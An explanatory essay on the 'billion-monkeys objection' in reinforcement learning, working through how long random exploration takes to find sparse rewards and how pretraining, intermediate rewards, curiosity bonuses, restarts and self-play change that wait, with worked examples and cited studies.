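# The billion-monkeys objection: can random exploration find a sparse reward in reinforcement learning?

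## The objection, the reply and the terms they need

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. It acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and gradually favours actions that scored well. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and developers now use the same method to train language models. The billion-monkeys objection is that reinforcement learning cannot get started on hard problems, because the learner would have to find its first reward by luck.

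The objection is named after a thought experiment in which a billion monkeys sit at identical two-button machines and press at random. Only one sequence of presses delivers a banana. If that sequence is thirty presses long, there are about 1.07 billion possible sequences, so the monkeys can expect roughly one banana between them each time they all try. If it is sixty presses long and each monkey presses once a second, the first banana will take about 2,200 years on average. At a hundred presses, the average wait is nearly 300,000 times the present age of the universe. A monkey that has never had a banana also has no reason to change how it presses. According to the objection, an agent that must complete a long task before it receives any reward is in the same position.

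### How a reward changes behaviour

Researchers call the learning system the agent. Its policy, now usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode (for language models, also a rollout) is one complete attempt at a task. The agent completes an episode and receives any reward it earned, and a learning algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent uses the adjusted policy in the next episode.

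*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) describes about the smallest agent that can still learn something. It is a simulated creature with four neurons, two for its eyes and two for its flippers, and three numbers determine all of its wiring. Its task is to steer into the light. Before each trial, the program changes the three numbers slightly at random. If the trial goes better than earlier ones, the program shifts the wiring in the direction of that change, and if it goes worse, in the opposite direction. The creature learns only from this comparison between trials, so if it collected the same amount of light every time, there would be no better direction to shift in.

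Suppose the winning sequence on the monkeys' machine is shortened to two presses, B then A, and an agent starts out equally likely to press either button each time. If its first four episodes are AA, BA, AB and BB, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. A common learning rule credits each episode with its reward minus the average, so BA gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The credits total +0.5 for episodes that began with B and −0.5 for those that began with A, so the rule makes B more likely as the first press. The same calculation makes A more likely as the second press.

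If the update raises both of those probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6, the success probability (the chance that one episode earns the reward) rises from 25% to 36%. The agent then has more successful episodes to learn from, and before long it presses B and then A nearly every time.

Suppose instead that all four episodes had failed. The average is 0, every credit is 0, and the update leaves the policy unchanged. Some versions of the rule skip the subtraction and use the raw reward as the credit, but every credit is still 0. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. If those estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, they stay at zero.

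### The argument in premises

Designers usually care about one outcome, such as a won game or a right answer. The reward for that outcome is the final reward, and any reward that the agent receives on the way there is an intermediate reward. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is sparse. In these terms the objection is short:

1. At the start, the agent acts at random.
2. Only the final reward can change the agent's policy.
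3. An agent that acts at random almost never earns the final reward.
4. Therefore the policy stays as it was, and learning never starts.

The argument has force because an agent that has earned no reward does not change. It does not even learn what to avoid, so after a million failures it is still acting at random, and its next attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first.

People who build such agents describe the difficulty in nearly the same words. Uber researchers introducing Go-Explore, a method for hard video games, wrote that where rewards are infrequent, random actions are "unlikely to ever produce reward", which makes learning impossible. Their example was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a paper on the same method, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) wrote that an agent in a sparse-reward problem may have to take hundreds of precisely chosen actions, or more,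 between rewards. Both texts present this as a problem that their method is meant to solve, so they are good evidence that the difficulty exists but not that it is insurmountable.

The reply leaves the third premise alone. It grants that random behaviour almost never earns a rare reward, and attacks the other two:

1. A capable agent does not act at random, because earlier training has already made sensible sequences of actions far likelier than senseless ones. (This denies premise 1, that the agent starts out acting at random.)
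2. The agent soon meets smaller rewards along the way, and each of them changes its policy. (This denies premise 2, that only the final reward teaches.)
3. Where a task offers no smaller rewards, the agent can generate its own, for example a novelty bonus for reaching an unfamiliar situation. (This also denies premise 2.)
4. Therefore the policy improves before the agent has earned the final reward even once, and the success probability rises until the final reward comes within reach. (This denies the conclusion.)

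For a language model, the earlier training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text before it receives any reward. A pretrained model produces sentences and attempted solutions, where a random agent would produce random strings of letters. The novelty bonus matters most for agents without such training. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* (2018), the researchers expected curiosity to drive an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* to discover rooms and interact with objects. An agent that does this is learning something before it scores any points.

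But non-random behaviour can make a reward harder to find. In 2002 lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth left a computer keyboard in an enclosure with six macaques at Paignton Zoo in England. Over about seven weeks the animals produced five pages, largely of the letter S. Mike Phillips, who directed the university institute behind the project, concluded that monkeys are not random generators, because the macaques had noticed that typing a letter made something happen on the screen. Real monkeys therefore do not satisfy premise 1, but a typist with a strong preference for S is less likely than a random one to produce *Hamlet*. The reply works only if the agent's habits lead it towards the reward, which depends on the task and on what the agent learned before.

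Both the objection and the reply are older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky argued that a program doing a large search must use whatever its designers know in advance to guide its attempts, and must also use the results it obtains along the way. These are the two main parts of the reply, though Minsky was less optimistic about the second than the reply tends to be. He pointed out that being able to tell a better attempt from a worse one does not by itself beat trying everything. The program must also be able to identify which new attempts resemble the good ones, so that it can try those next.

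On hard problems, a program often can't tell whether one attempt is better than another. Minsky observed that a small change in an attempt usually makes either no difference to the performance or a very large one, and he named this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after flat-topped hills. A program that takes small steps across the flat part wanders without learning anything. Minsky thought the more basic trouble on really difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all, although he wrote that getting stuck on a minor peak is often supposed to be the chief danger. The second part of the reply has the same problem wherever the program can't reach the smaller rewards either.

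### Eventually, and in time

The word "ever" in Uber's sentence mixes two questions: whether a random agent is certain to succeed given unlimited attempts, and whether it will succeed within a time anyone could wait. The answers differ, and a lot of confusion about typing monkeys comes from answering one question when someone has asked the other.

For unlimited time, the infinite monkey theorem answers the question. A monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. To prove this, suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, where p is greater than zero. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. An agent that gives every action some chance and can restart the task as often as it likes will therefore earn any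 reward that some sequence of actions can reach, so the claim that learning *never* starts is false if taken literally.

This guarantee covers only agents that keep acting at random. An agent that learns can lose it, because learning may lower p from one attempt to the next, and if p falls fast enough, the chance of never succeeding no longer shrinks to zero. *Pitfall*, another Atari game, shows how this might happen. Many actions, such as running into an enemy, lose the player a few points, and the treasures are hard to reach. According to Uber, most algorithms learn not to move, so they never collect the treasures. The agent does receive rewards along the way, as the reply requires, but they make it worse at finding treasure than it would be if it acted at random.

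The answer is different when time is limited. Émile Borel, the French mathematician usually credited with the monkeys, used them in a 1913 article to show how *unlikely* an event can be. In 2024, Woodcock and Falletta set a time limit in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*. They assumed a keyboard of 30 keys, each equally likely at every press, and one press per second, day and night. They gave each chimpanzee a working life of 10⁹ seconds, a little over 30 years. They also allowed for the whole present population of about 200,000 chimpanzees to type, with its size staying constant until the heat death of the universe in 10¹⁰⁰ years. The table gives their results for four texts.

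| Text | Expected keystrokes | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before all living chimpanzees die | Chance before the universe ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 5% | almost certain | almost certain |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10³³ | 10⁻²⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | almost certain |
| *Curious George*, a children's book of about 1,800 words | 10¹⁵¹⁵⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵¹⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵¹⁴¹ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³ |
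| The works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words | 10⁷⁴⁴⁸³⁶⁶ | 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁸³⁵⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁸³⁵² | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁸²⁵⁴ |

The exact figures for the longer texts matter less than how little the generous assumptions help. On these assumptions, the chimpanzees would press about 6 × 10¹¹² keys before the end of the universe, enough for a fair chance at one particular text of about 76 characters, roughly a line of print. A billion times as many typists would cut the expected wait by a factor of a billion, but that only takes 9 off an exponent of more than seven million. On a 30-key keyboard, a billion times as much typing adds about six characters to the length of text they have a fair chance of producing.

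Woodcock told CNN that the theorem is true but has "no relevance to our own universe", as Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds* reports. Minsky had already made the same distinction for computers. He wrote that every well-defined problem is in one sense trivial, since a blind search through all possibilities will eventually find the solution if there is one. But searching all the paths through a game of checkers involves some 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and chess involves about 10¹²⁰. He reckoned that the chess search would take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one parallel computer, and concluded that better hardware alone would not solve the problem.

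The objection is therefore much stronger if "never" means "not within any feasible time", and that is the reading worth arguing about. But the figures for the chimpanzees don't transfer directly to an agent playing a game or a language model working on a proof. The typewriter is close to the worst case, because only one text counts and a single wrong key makes the attempt fail. In most tasks, many different sequences of actions earn the reward, a player can often recover from a mistake, and a reward may come very late without being rare.

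## How long random search takes to find one reward

The wait for a first reward depends only on p, the probability that a single episode succeeds. Suppose p stays the same from one episode to the next, as it does for an agent that has learned nothing, and let E be the expected number of episodes up to and including the first success. The agent always runs one episode, and with probability 1 − p it fails and expects to need E more. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance of at least one success in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

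The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. When p is small, a searcher has a 50% chance of success after about 0.69/p episodes, a 63% chance after 1/p, and a 99% chance only after about 4.6/p. Woodcock and Falletta found that the wait for their typing chimpanzees very nearly follows an exponential distribution, so a chimpanzee that has typed for thirty years without success has nearly the same expected remaining wait as one that has just started.

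We can find p for a particular task by counting the sequences of actions. With A actions available at each of N steps, there are A^N possible sequences. If M of them earn the reward, and the agent chooses every action with equal probability, then p = M/A^N and the expected number of attempts is A^N/M.

### Sixty steps with four actions

A task with four actions at each of sixty steps has 4⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. If only one sequence is rewarded, a single random searcher making one complete attempt per second would need about 4 × 10²⁸ years on average to find it. A billion monkeys searching at the same rate would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the present age of the universe.

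As with the typing chimpanzees, adding searchers helps little. Each extra step multiplies the wait by four, so in a given time K searchers can solve a task log₄ K steps longer than one searcher can. For a billion searchers, that is about 15 steps. In a year, one searcher can expect to solve a task of about 12 steps, and a billion searchers a task of about 27. Increasing a machine's speed from one attempt per second to a million would add about 10 steps.

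Trying the sequences in a cleverer order hardly helps when only one of them works, because a failed attempt rules out one sequence and provides no information about the others. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, considered deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They proved that for every learning algorithm there is some task of this kind on which it must try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. A random searcher, which sometimes repeats itself, needs 0.69 times as many attempts as there are sequences for the same chance. On a combination lock, then, random search is only about 40% slower than the best possible method.

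### Reversible and irreversible mistakes

Many tasks are unlike combination locks, and their layout can affect search time far more than their length does. One example is a corridor with positions numbered from 0 to N and a reward at N. The agent starts at 0 and steps left or right at random. A wall at 0 means that either choice there takes the agent to position 1.

Let tᵢ be the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from position i to position i + 1. From 0 it needs one step. From any later position i, it steps right half the time and otherwise falls back to i − 1, from which it must return to i before trying again. So tᵢ = 1 + ½(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ), which simplifies to tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + 2. The stages therefore take 1, 3, 5, … steps on average, and since the first N odd numbers add up to N², the agent needs an average of N² steps to get from 0 to N.

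If one rule changes, so that any step to the left sends the agent back to 0 and choosing left at 0 leaves it there, the agent must move right N times in a row to reach the reward. Let T_k be the expected number of steps to get k moves to the right in a row. After k − 1 of them, the agent takes one more step, and half the time it has to start again from 0. So T_k = T_{k−1} + 1 + ½T_k, or T_k = 2T_{k−1} + 2, and reaching the reward takes 2^(N+1) − 2 steps on average. Each extra position roughly doubles that number. The table assumes one step per second.

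| Length of corridor | A wrong step costs one position | A wrong step sends the agent back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 steps (under 2 minutes) | 2,046 steps (34 minutes) |
| 20 | 400 steps (7 minutes) | 2,097,150 steps (24 days) |
| 60 | 3,600 steps (1 hour) | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps (73 billion years) |

The shortest path to the reward is N steps in both corridors, so distance is a poor predictor of how hard a reward is to find by chance.

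*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) gives a condition, locally symmetric actions, that is sufficient for a task to resemble the forgiving corridor. Every action that leads from one situation to another must have a matching action that leads back with the same probability. A random walk then spends a reasonable share of its time in every situation, and the time an agent needs to try everything grows only as a fixed power of the task's size. In the corridor with resets, by contrast, the walker's share of time halves with each position further along. Most grid mazes meet the condition, as do some versions of Taxi, a standard test in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid.

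Liu and Brunskill used the same idea to explain why early Atari-playing agents learned *Pong* fairly easily with simple random exploration but struggled with *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, death returns the player to a starting point, as in the corridor with resets. *Pong* also restarts, but from positions spread more evenly over the game. The analogy is plausible, but they had to ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the field to fit *Pong* to their condition, and they did not calculate a waiting time for either game.

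### The lower bound of Osband and colleagues

This arithmetic can still apply to a learning agent that usually follows its current best policy and deviates from it only now and then. Two common ways of deviating are ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration, which researchers call dithering. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Under Boltzmann exploration, it gives every action some chance, with better chances for actions of higher estimated value. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proved that on a simple chain neither method is any better than pure chance until the first reward arrives.

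Their chain has S states in a row. The agent starts each episode at the left end, and the episode lasts S − 1 steps, just long enough to reach the right end. A move to the left always works. A move to the right works with probability 1 − 1/S, and otherwise takes the agent left. Only the right-hand end pays a reward. The agent therefore has to choose right at every step, and even then it succeeds with probability p* = (1 − 1/S)^(S−1), which is about 37% for a long chain. The proof has four steps:

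1. Before the agent first reaches the right-hand end, every reward it has received is zero.
2. The learning algorithm fits its value estimates to those rewards, so it estimates a value of zero for every action in every state.
3. When all the estimates are equal, ε-greedy exploration breaks the tie at random and Boltzmann exploration gives every action the same probability. Either way, the agent acts uniformly at random.
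4. Its chance of success in each episode is therefore p*/2^(S−1), and the expected number of episodes until the first success is at least 2^(S−1) − 1.

With 61 states, the agent must move right 60 times, so the bound is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ episodes. Occasional slips make the actual average nearly three times that.

The bound holds however the agent generalises from one state to another, because every reward it has seen so far is zero. Osband and colleagues report a similar result for policy gradient algorithms, which include the rule of crediting each episode with its reward minus the average.

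The second step of the proof is less secure for neural networks. A network starts with random weights, so its first estimates are not exactly equal and the agent has arbitrary preferences from the start. If it happened to prefer right everywhere, it would succeed almost at once. The later example in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* by Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) swaps the meanings of the two actions at random from state to state. Pressing button 1 might move the agent right in one state and left in another, so no starting preference helps on average.

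In that example, the agent descends through a square grid of N rows. Each action moves it down one row and one column left or right. A chest in the bottom right-hand corner contains either treasure or a bomb, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. A random agent does this with probability 1/2^N. With fifty rows, it needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ episodes on average to reach the chest (the paper's figure of over a quintillion is about a thousand times too high).

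Each move to the right along this route also carries a small penalty, so an agent that always follows its best estimate learns to move left and never reaches the chest. A dithering agent eventually reaches it, but the number of episodes this takes grows as 2^N. An agent that moves right wherever it has learned which button does that, and guesses elsewhere, learns the best policy in (N + 1)/2 episodes on average, or about 25 for fifty rows. It learns the correct button in at least one more cell on the diagonal each episode and uses that knowledge in the next.

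This last agent needed to know in advance that moving right was worth trying. But more general methods, including the randomized value functions that Osband and colleagues propose, also need a number of episodes proportional to N, so the exponential wait here is due to dithering. Unlike in the combination lock, where every method is slow, the agent can recognise a cell it has visited before and continue from there. For deterministic tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues cite an upper bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that steers towards actions it has not yet tried. The bound is the number of states times the number of actions times the episode length, which comes to 7,320 steps for a chain of 61 states without slips.

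### Cover time

If nobody knows where the reward is, a natural measure of the search is the cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state at least once from the worst starting point. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea into reinforcement learning and proved that the expected time to reach an unknown goal is never longer than the cover time.

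Cover times vary widely with layout. On a ring of n states, a random walk takes about n²/2 steps to visit them all, according to *Many Random Walks Are Faster Than One* by Alon, Avin and colleagues (2007), although walking steadily in one direction would take only n. If every state connects to every other, the walk takes about n log n steps. For a thousand states that is roughly 7,000 steps, compared with 500,000 on the ring. The slowest layouts take on the order of n³ steps. These figures are for networks in which every connection runs both ways. The corridor with resets has one-way connections, which is how its wait can grow exponentially.

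Even a cover time of n³ steps is too long if n, the number of states, is very large. When a monkey types without a delete key, every different string is a different state, so a sixty-step task with four keys has more than 10³⁶ states. The cover time can be short only if many different sequences lead to the same state, as they do in a maze.

Bottlenecks also slow a random walk, because it seldom passes through them. Jinnai and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving the agent options, which are ready-made sequences of actions that carry it from one state to a distant one. In a maze of four rooms, eight options cut the expected cover time from about 1,095 steps to 672. Their method chooses the options from a map of the task, which the agent must have or learn first. They also warn that an added connection makes the cover time longer on some layouts.

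### Parallel copies and restarts

Random walkers that start from the same place may not all contribute equally, as a billion monkeys at separate locks do, because they tend to visit the same states. Alon and colleagues showed that on a ring, k walkers are faster than one only by a factor that grows as log k, because they mostly follow the same paths. On grids of two or more dimensions, and on many other networks, k walkers are about k times as fast as one, provided k is small compared with the size of the network.

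Occasionally the gain is much larger. Alon and colleagues describe a barbell, two dense clusters joined by a single path. A single walker that enters one cluster rarely gets out to visit the other. If about log n walkers start in the middle, some are likely to enter each cluster, and the cover time falls from about n² to about n. *Multiple Random Walks on Graphs* (2020) cites a result that the speed-up is proportional to the number of walkers as long as each walk lasts at least the mixing time. The mixing time is how long a walk needs before its position no longer depends on where it began.

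In practice, total computing time is usually fixed, so adding walkers leaves less time for each. *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* (Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues, 2025) works out how to divide that time. In its example, a walker must climb to a distant level, but at each step it moves up with probability 0.45 and down with probability 0.55, so it tends to sink. The walkers share a budget of 300 steps per unit of distance to the target. For distant targets, the chance that at least one walker succeeds rises in proportion to the number of walkers, up to 29. Beyond 30, the chance is exponentially lower than for a single walker with the whole budget.

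The threshold follows from how fast a successful walker climbs. A typical walker sinks by 0.1 units per step. The rare walker that reaches a distant target climbs at about the same rate, so it takes about 10 steps per unit of distance. More time barely improves the odds, because a walker that has not arrived by then has probably sunk out of reach. With less time, even a lucky walker usually falls short. A budget of 300 steps per unit of distance therefore allows just under thirty useful attempts.

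Running walkers in parallel helps, but not enough to make reaching a distant target likely. If the target is 100 units up, a single walker with unlimited time reaches it with probability (0.45/0.55)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. With 29 walkers, the probability that at least one reaches it is about 60 in a billion.

Restarting from promising positions can help much more. Garcia and colleagues analysed a scheme that replaces any walker that falls below its starting level with a new one at a position typical of the walkers still in play. In the simplest continuous version of the problem, with downward drift μ and a target at distance x, the chance of success without restarts shrinks as e^(−2μx). With restarts it shrinks as e^(−μx), multiplied by the time budget, so the difficulty still grows exponentially with distance but at half the rate. Ignoring constant factors, a chance of one in a billion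 becomes about one in 30,000, times the budget.

In one of their simulations, a walker starting at 0 had a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of ever reaching level 50. Restarting it at random heights averaging about 10 raised their rough estimate to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per restart. But by the same formula, about 85% of the successes come from restarts within one unit of the target. An agent that could start there would have little left to explore, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks, and the benefit of restarting depends on how the agent gets to promising positions.

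Returning an agent to its starting point requires no such knowledge. That rule made the corridor hopeless, but it can help in open spaces. On an infinite line, an unbiased random walker will eventually reach any given point, but the average wait is infinite. Occasional resets to the start make it finite. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) found a similar effect on a large open grid, where moderately frequent resets helped random walkers find the goal sooner by bringing back those that had strayed too far. On a smaller grid the resets slowed the search, and on the large one very frequent resets cut off too many walkers before they could reach the goal.

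Resets helped learning more than they helped the search. The routes that still reached the goal were shorter, so the agent's value estimates spread back from the goal to the start in fewer episodes. Zhou and colleagues also tested a neural-network agent on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they deepened the valley and rewarded only the escape, moderately frequent resets sped up training, but very frequent ones kept the car from building momentum. Resets did not help in the standard valley, where the agent reliably found the way out without them.

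### How many sequences succeed

The sixty-step example had a single rewarded sequence, so M was 1. The objection holds only if M is tiny compared with the number of possible sequences, and small changes to the task can make that false. Suppose two of the four actions, or three, are acceptable at every step, and the agent earns the reward if it never chooses a bad one.

| Acceptable actions at each step | Rewarded sequences | Average wait for one searcher | Average wait for a billion |
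|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 × 10²⁸ years | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 2 of 4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |
| 3 of 4 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1 year | a fraction of a second |

The wait depends on the share of all sequences that succeed, so a large number of successful sequences, M, is not enough by itself. If two actions are acceptable at each step, more than a billion billion sequences succeed, but a single searcher would still wait longer than the age of the universe. The number of steps that require a particular action is just as important. If only ten of the sixty steps do, and the agent may do anything at the others, a single searcher needs about 12 days.

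The forgiving corridor is easy for the same reason. If it is sixty positions long and an episode lasts sixty steps, 2 of the 2⁶⁰ possible sequences reach the end, since the first step can go either way. If the episode lasts 3,600 steps, about 63% of all possible sequences reach the end at some point, and nearly all of those move back and forth on the way.

Experiments suggest that random search often succeeds on standard benchmarks. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) gave small neural networks random weights and tested them on classic control tasks without any training. The networks often performed well, and the researchers concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. Random *actions* might not have done as well. A network with fixed weights, even random ones, responds to the same situation in the same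 way each time, and that consistency may be much of what a balancing or steering task requires.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a broader test on 155 deterministic tasks, drawn from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of a set of generated games called Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. They enumerated every state in each task, which let them calculate exactly how much reward an agent would collect on average if it took a given action and then played at random. In 104 of the tasks, about two-thirds, an agent that always chose the action with the highest average reward would play perfectly. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found a perfect policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

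That result does not by itself prove that random play succeeds often, because even a combination lock has the same property. Under random play, pressing the correct first button leads to slightly more reward on average than pressing a wrong one, but detecting the difference would take an astronomical number of attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also considered how many random attempts an agent needs to tell good actions from bad. They combined this with the number of steps the agent must plan ahead into a measure called the effective horizon. The amount of experience required grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than the full length of the task, and in most of the 155 tasks the effective horizon was much shorter.

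So the worst case is a poor prediction for these benchmarks, but the benchmarks favour random exploration. Their episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, some because the researchers shortened them to keep the number of states manageable. Many of the Atari games also award points throughout play, so an agent can learn from those points without reaching a distant final outcome.

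## Why a late reward differs from a rare one

Researchers use "sparse" for two different conditions. A reward is rare if only a tiny share of possible behaviours earns it, and late if it comes only after many actions. Guessing the six-digit code to a lock is a task with a rare reward but no delay. The lock responds at once, but a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. In Go, the reward is late but not rare. The players receive no reward until the game ends, often after more than 200 moves, but a random player wins about half the time against another random player.

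A random Go player facing an equal opponent wins about half its games, so it needs about two games on average to get its first win. The average wait for a first reward is 1/p games, where p is the probability of a reward in each game, and it does not depend on the astronomical number of possible games. The billion-monkeys objection therefore does not apply to Go between equals, even if the only reward comes at the end of the game.

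### What a late reward costs

A late reward still causes trouble, because the agent can't tell from a win which of its moves helped. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, in an artificial game of 61 choices, each either good or bad, suppose the agent wins if more than half of its choices are good. A random agent wins half its games. Making a good choice instead of a bad one at any one step raises its chance of winning from 44.9% to 55.1%. That gap is hard to see in ten games, but after a thousand it is about three times as large as the typical random error in measuring it, and the same thousand games can be used to measure the gap at all 61 steps.

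If the rules change so that all 61 choices must be good, a random agent needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ games to win once. Doubling the number of choices roughly doubles the experience needed in the majority game, but it squares the number of games needed for one win in the strict version. Real games don't fit either model exactly, because the value of one move depends on the others.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a separate test for each difficulty. In the memory task, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and must choose the matching action at the last. A guess is right half the time however long the episode lasts, so the reward comes late but isn't rare. The other test, DeepSea, is a version of the grid described earlier, in which the agent must move right at every step to reach the far corner.

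They ran three learning algorithms on both the memory task and DeepSea. DQN learns a value for each action, and Bootstrapped DQN is a variant designed for exploration. A2C trains a policy and a value function together, and here its network could retain information from earlier steps. A2C did well on the memory task up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training procedure traced errors back through only 30 steps. The two versions of DQN could not retain earlier information and learned nothing if the signal came more than one step before the choice. On DeepSea, only Bootstrapped DQN did well.

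Better exploration did not help an agent that had forgotten the signal, nor did memory help one that had never found the corner, so a remedy for one problem can be useless for the other. This comparison isn't a fair ranking of the algorithms, since only one of them had a memory.

### How self-play keeps success common

Go has a late reward rather than a rare one only if the opponent is about as strong as the agent. A random player facing a champion would almost never win, so the reward would be rare even though the rules are the same. Self-play avoids this by having the agent play against a copy of itself.

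When an agent plays a game without draws against a copy of itself, and plays each colour equally often, its average probability of winning is exactly one half, even if one colour has an advantage. The opponent improves as the agent does, so this probability stays near one half throughout training. A batch of 64 games will almost certainly include both wins and losses. If the probability of success were one in a thousand, about 94% of such batches would contain no success. Draws reduce the number of informative games, but the decisive games are still split evenly.

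DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it beat a world-champion program in each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that only the method carried over between the games, because a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

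AlphaZero is strong evidence that an agent can learn from random play and a distant final reward, but weak evidence about rare rewards, because its training didn't involve them. Self-play also requires a contest in which the agent can play an opponent of equal strength. An agent searching alone for a treasure has no opponent to weaken, so the task sets its initial chance of success.

### A model in which delay and rarity vary separately

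*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyzes the distinction mathematically, using "spatially sparse" for rare rewards and "temporally sparse" for late ones. In the paper's model, an agent has a fixed amount of time to reach a target in a space of D dimensions. The agent divides that time into M steps and chooses a velocity at each one, with some random variation. Almost all of its reward depends on how close to the target it finishes, and a small penalty discourages wasted effort. It learns by a standard rule that strengthens the actions in an episode in proportion to the episode's reward.

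Let d be the distance between the agent's average finishing point and the target. Let 1/√β be the target's effective radius, which includes the agent's own random variation, since an agent that varies more will hit a given target from further away. Then E = βd² is the squared distance measured in target radii. If the effort penalty is negligible, E changes over learning time τ as

dE/dτ = −c · E · e^(−E/2), where c = 2ηgβ(β/2π)^(D/2).

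Here η is the learning rate and g sets the size of the reward. The factor e^(−E/2) comes from the chance of hitting the target. Close to the target it is nearly 1, and the error shrinks by a constant percentage in each unit of time. Far away it is tiny, so the agent hardly moves. Solving the equation for a distant start gives a learning time of about

t ≈ (2/c) · e^(E₀/2) / E₀,

where E₀ is the starting value of E. The time is exponential in the square of the distance. An agent that starts six radii away needs nearly 9,000 times as long as one that starts four radii away.

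Extra dimensions have a similar effect, because the agent must get more coordinates right at once. If it typically starts two radii off in each coordinate, and the effective radius is 1, each extra dimension multiplies the learning time by about 18, ignoring a much weaker correction.

The number of steps, M, does not appear in the formula. Vastola and Rajan confirmed in one- and two-dimensional simulations that changing M makes little difference to the learning time. In their model, a late reward adds a second phase of learning. At first the agent reaches the target by a crooked route, since only the total movement matters for hitting it. The effort penalty then gradually straightens the route, and the remaining error shrinks by a constant percentage in each unit of time.

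### Why extra steps still hurt in a chain

In the chains and corridors with resets, by contrast, each extra step was another choice that had to be right, so it roughly halved the chance of success and doubled the wait. In the pursuit model, more steps divide the same journey into smaller pieces. The agent can make up for a bad move with a later one, and its chance of finishing near the target stays the same.

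A required choice in a chain is therefore more like an extra dimension in the pursuit model than an extra time step. Each required choice or dimension adds something that must be right in the same episode, which multiplies the learning time. Length alone is harmless in the model because Vastola and Rajan hold the starting distance fixed as the number of steps grows. If longer tasks also started the agent further from the target, the learning time would rise exponentially in this model too.

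They make several other simplifications, and some of them matter for the comparison:

- The learning rate rises in proportion to the number of steps. Without this, the learning time would be proportional to M, which is still far from exponential.
- The agent learns from the average over an effectively endless number of episodes, so its updates contain no random error. In practice that error is a large part of the cost of a late reward, as in the game of 61 choices.
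- The agent has separate adjustable numbers for each time step, and its response to what it observes is linear.
- The agent observes the situation once, at the start, and its actions do not affect the target.

Averaging also overstates how well the agent learns when rewards are rare. In the model, a distant agent still gets a tiny push towards the target, but a real agent with a limited number of episodes would usually never hit the target and so get no push. I therefore trust the model's contrast between exponential and non-exponential growth more than its result that delay has almost no effect.

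### When varied situations help

The exponential wait in the pursuit model depends on the agent exploring by the same amount throughout. Vastola and Rajan also calculated that the learning time grows only as the cube of the distance if the agent's random variation always matches the remaining distance, which keeps its chance of hitting the target reasonable. The table shows the times their formulas give, in arbitrary units, for an agent that must get within a tenth of a radius of the target. The fixed variation is small compared with the target.

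| Starting distance in target radii | Fixed variation | Variation matched to distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 220 | 37 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 120 |
| 8 | 1.3 trillion | 280 |

The best variation lies along the line between the agent's current finishing point and the target, but an agent that could identify this line would already have learned most of what it needs to.

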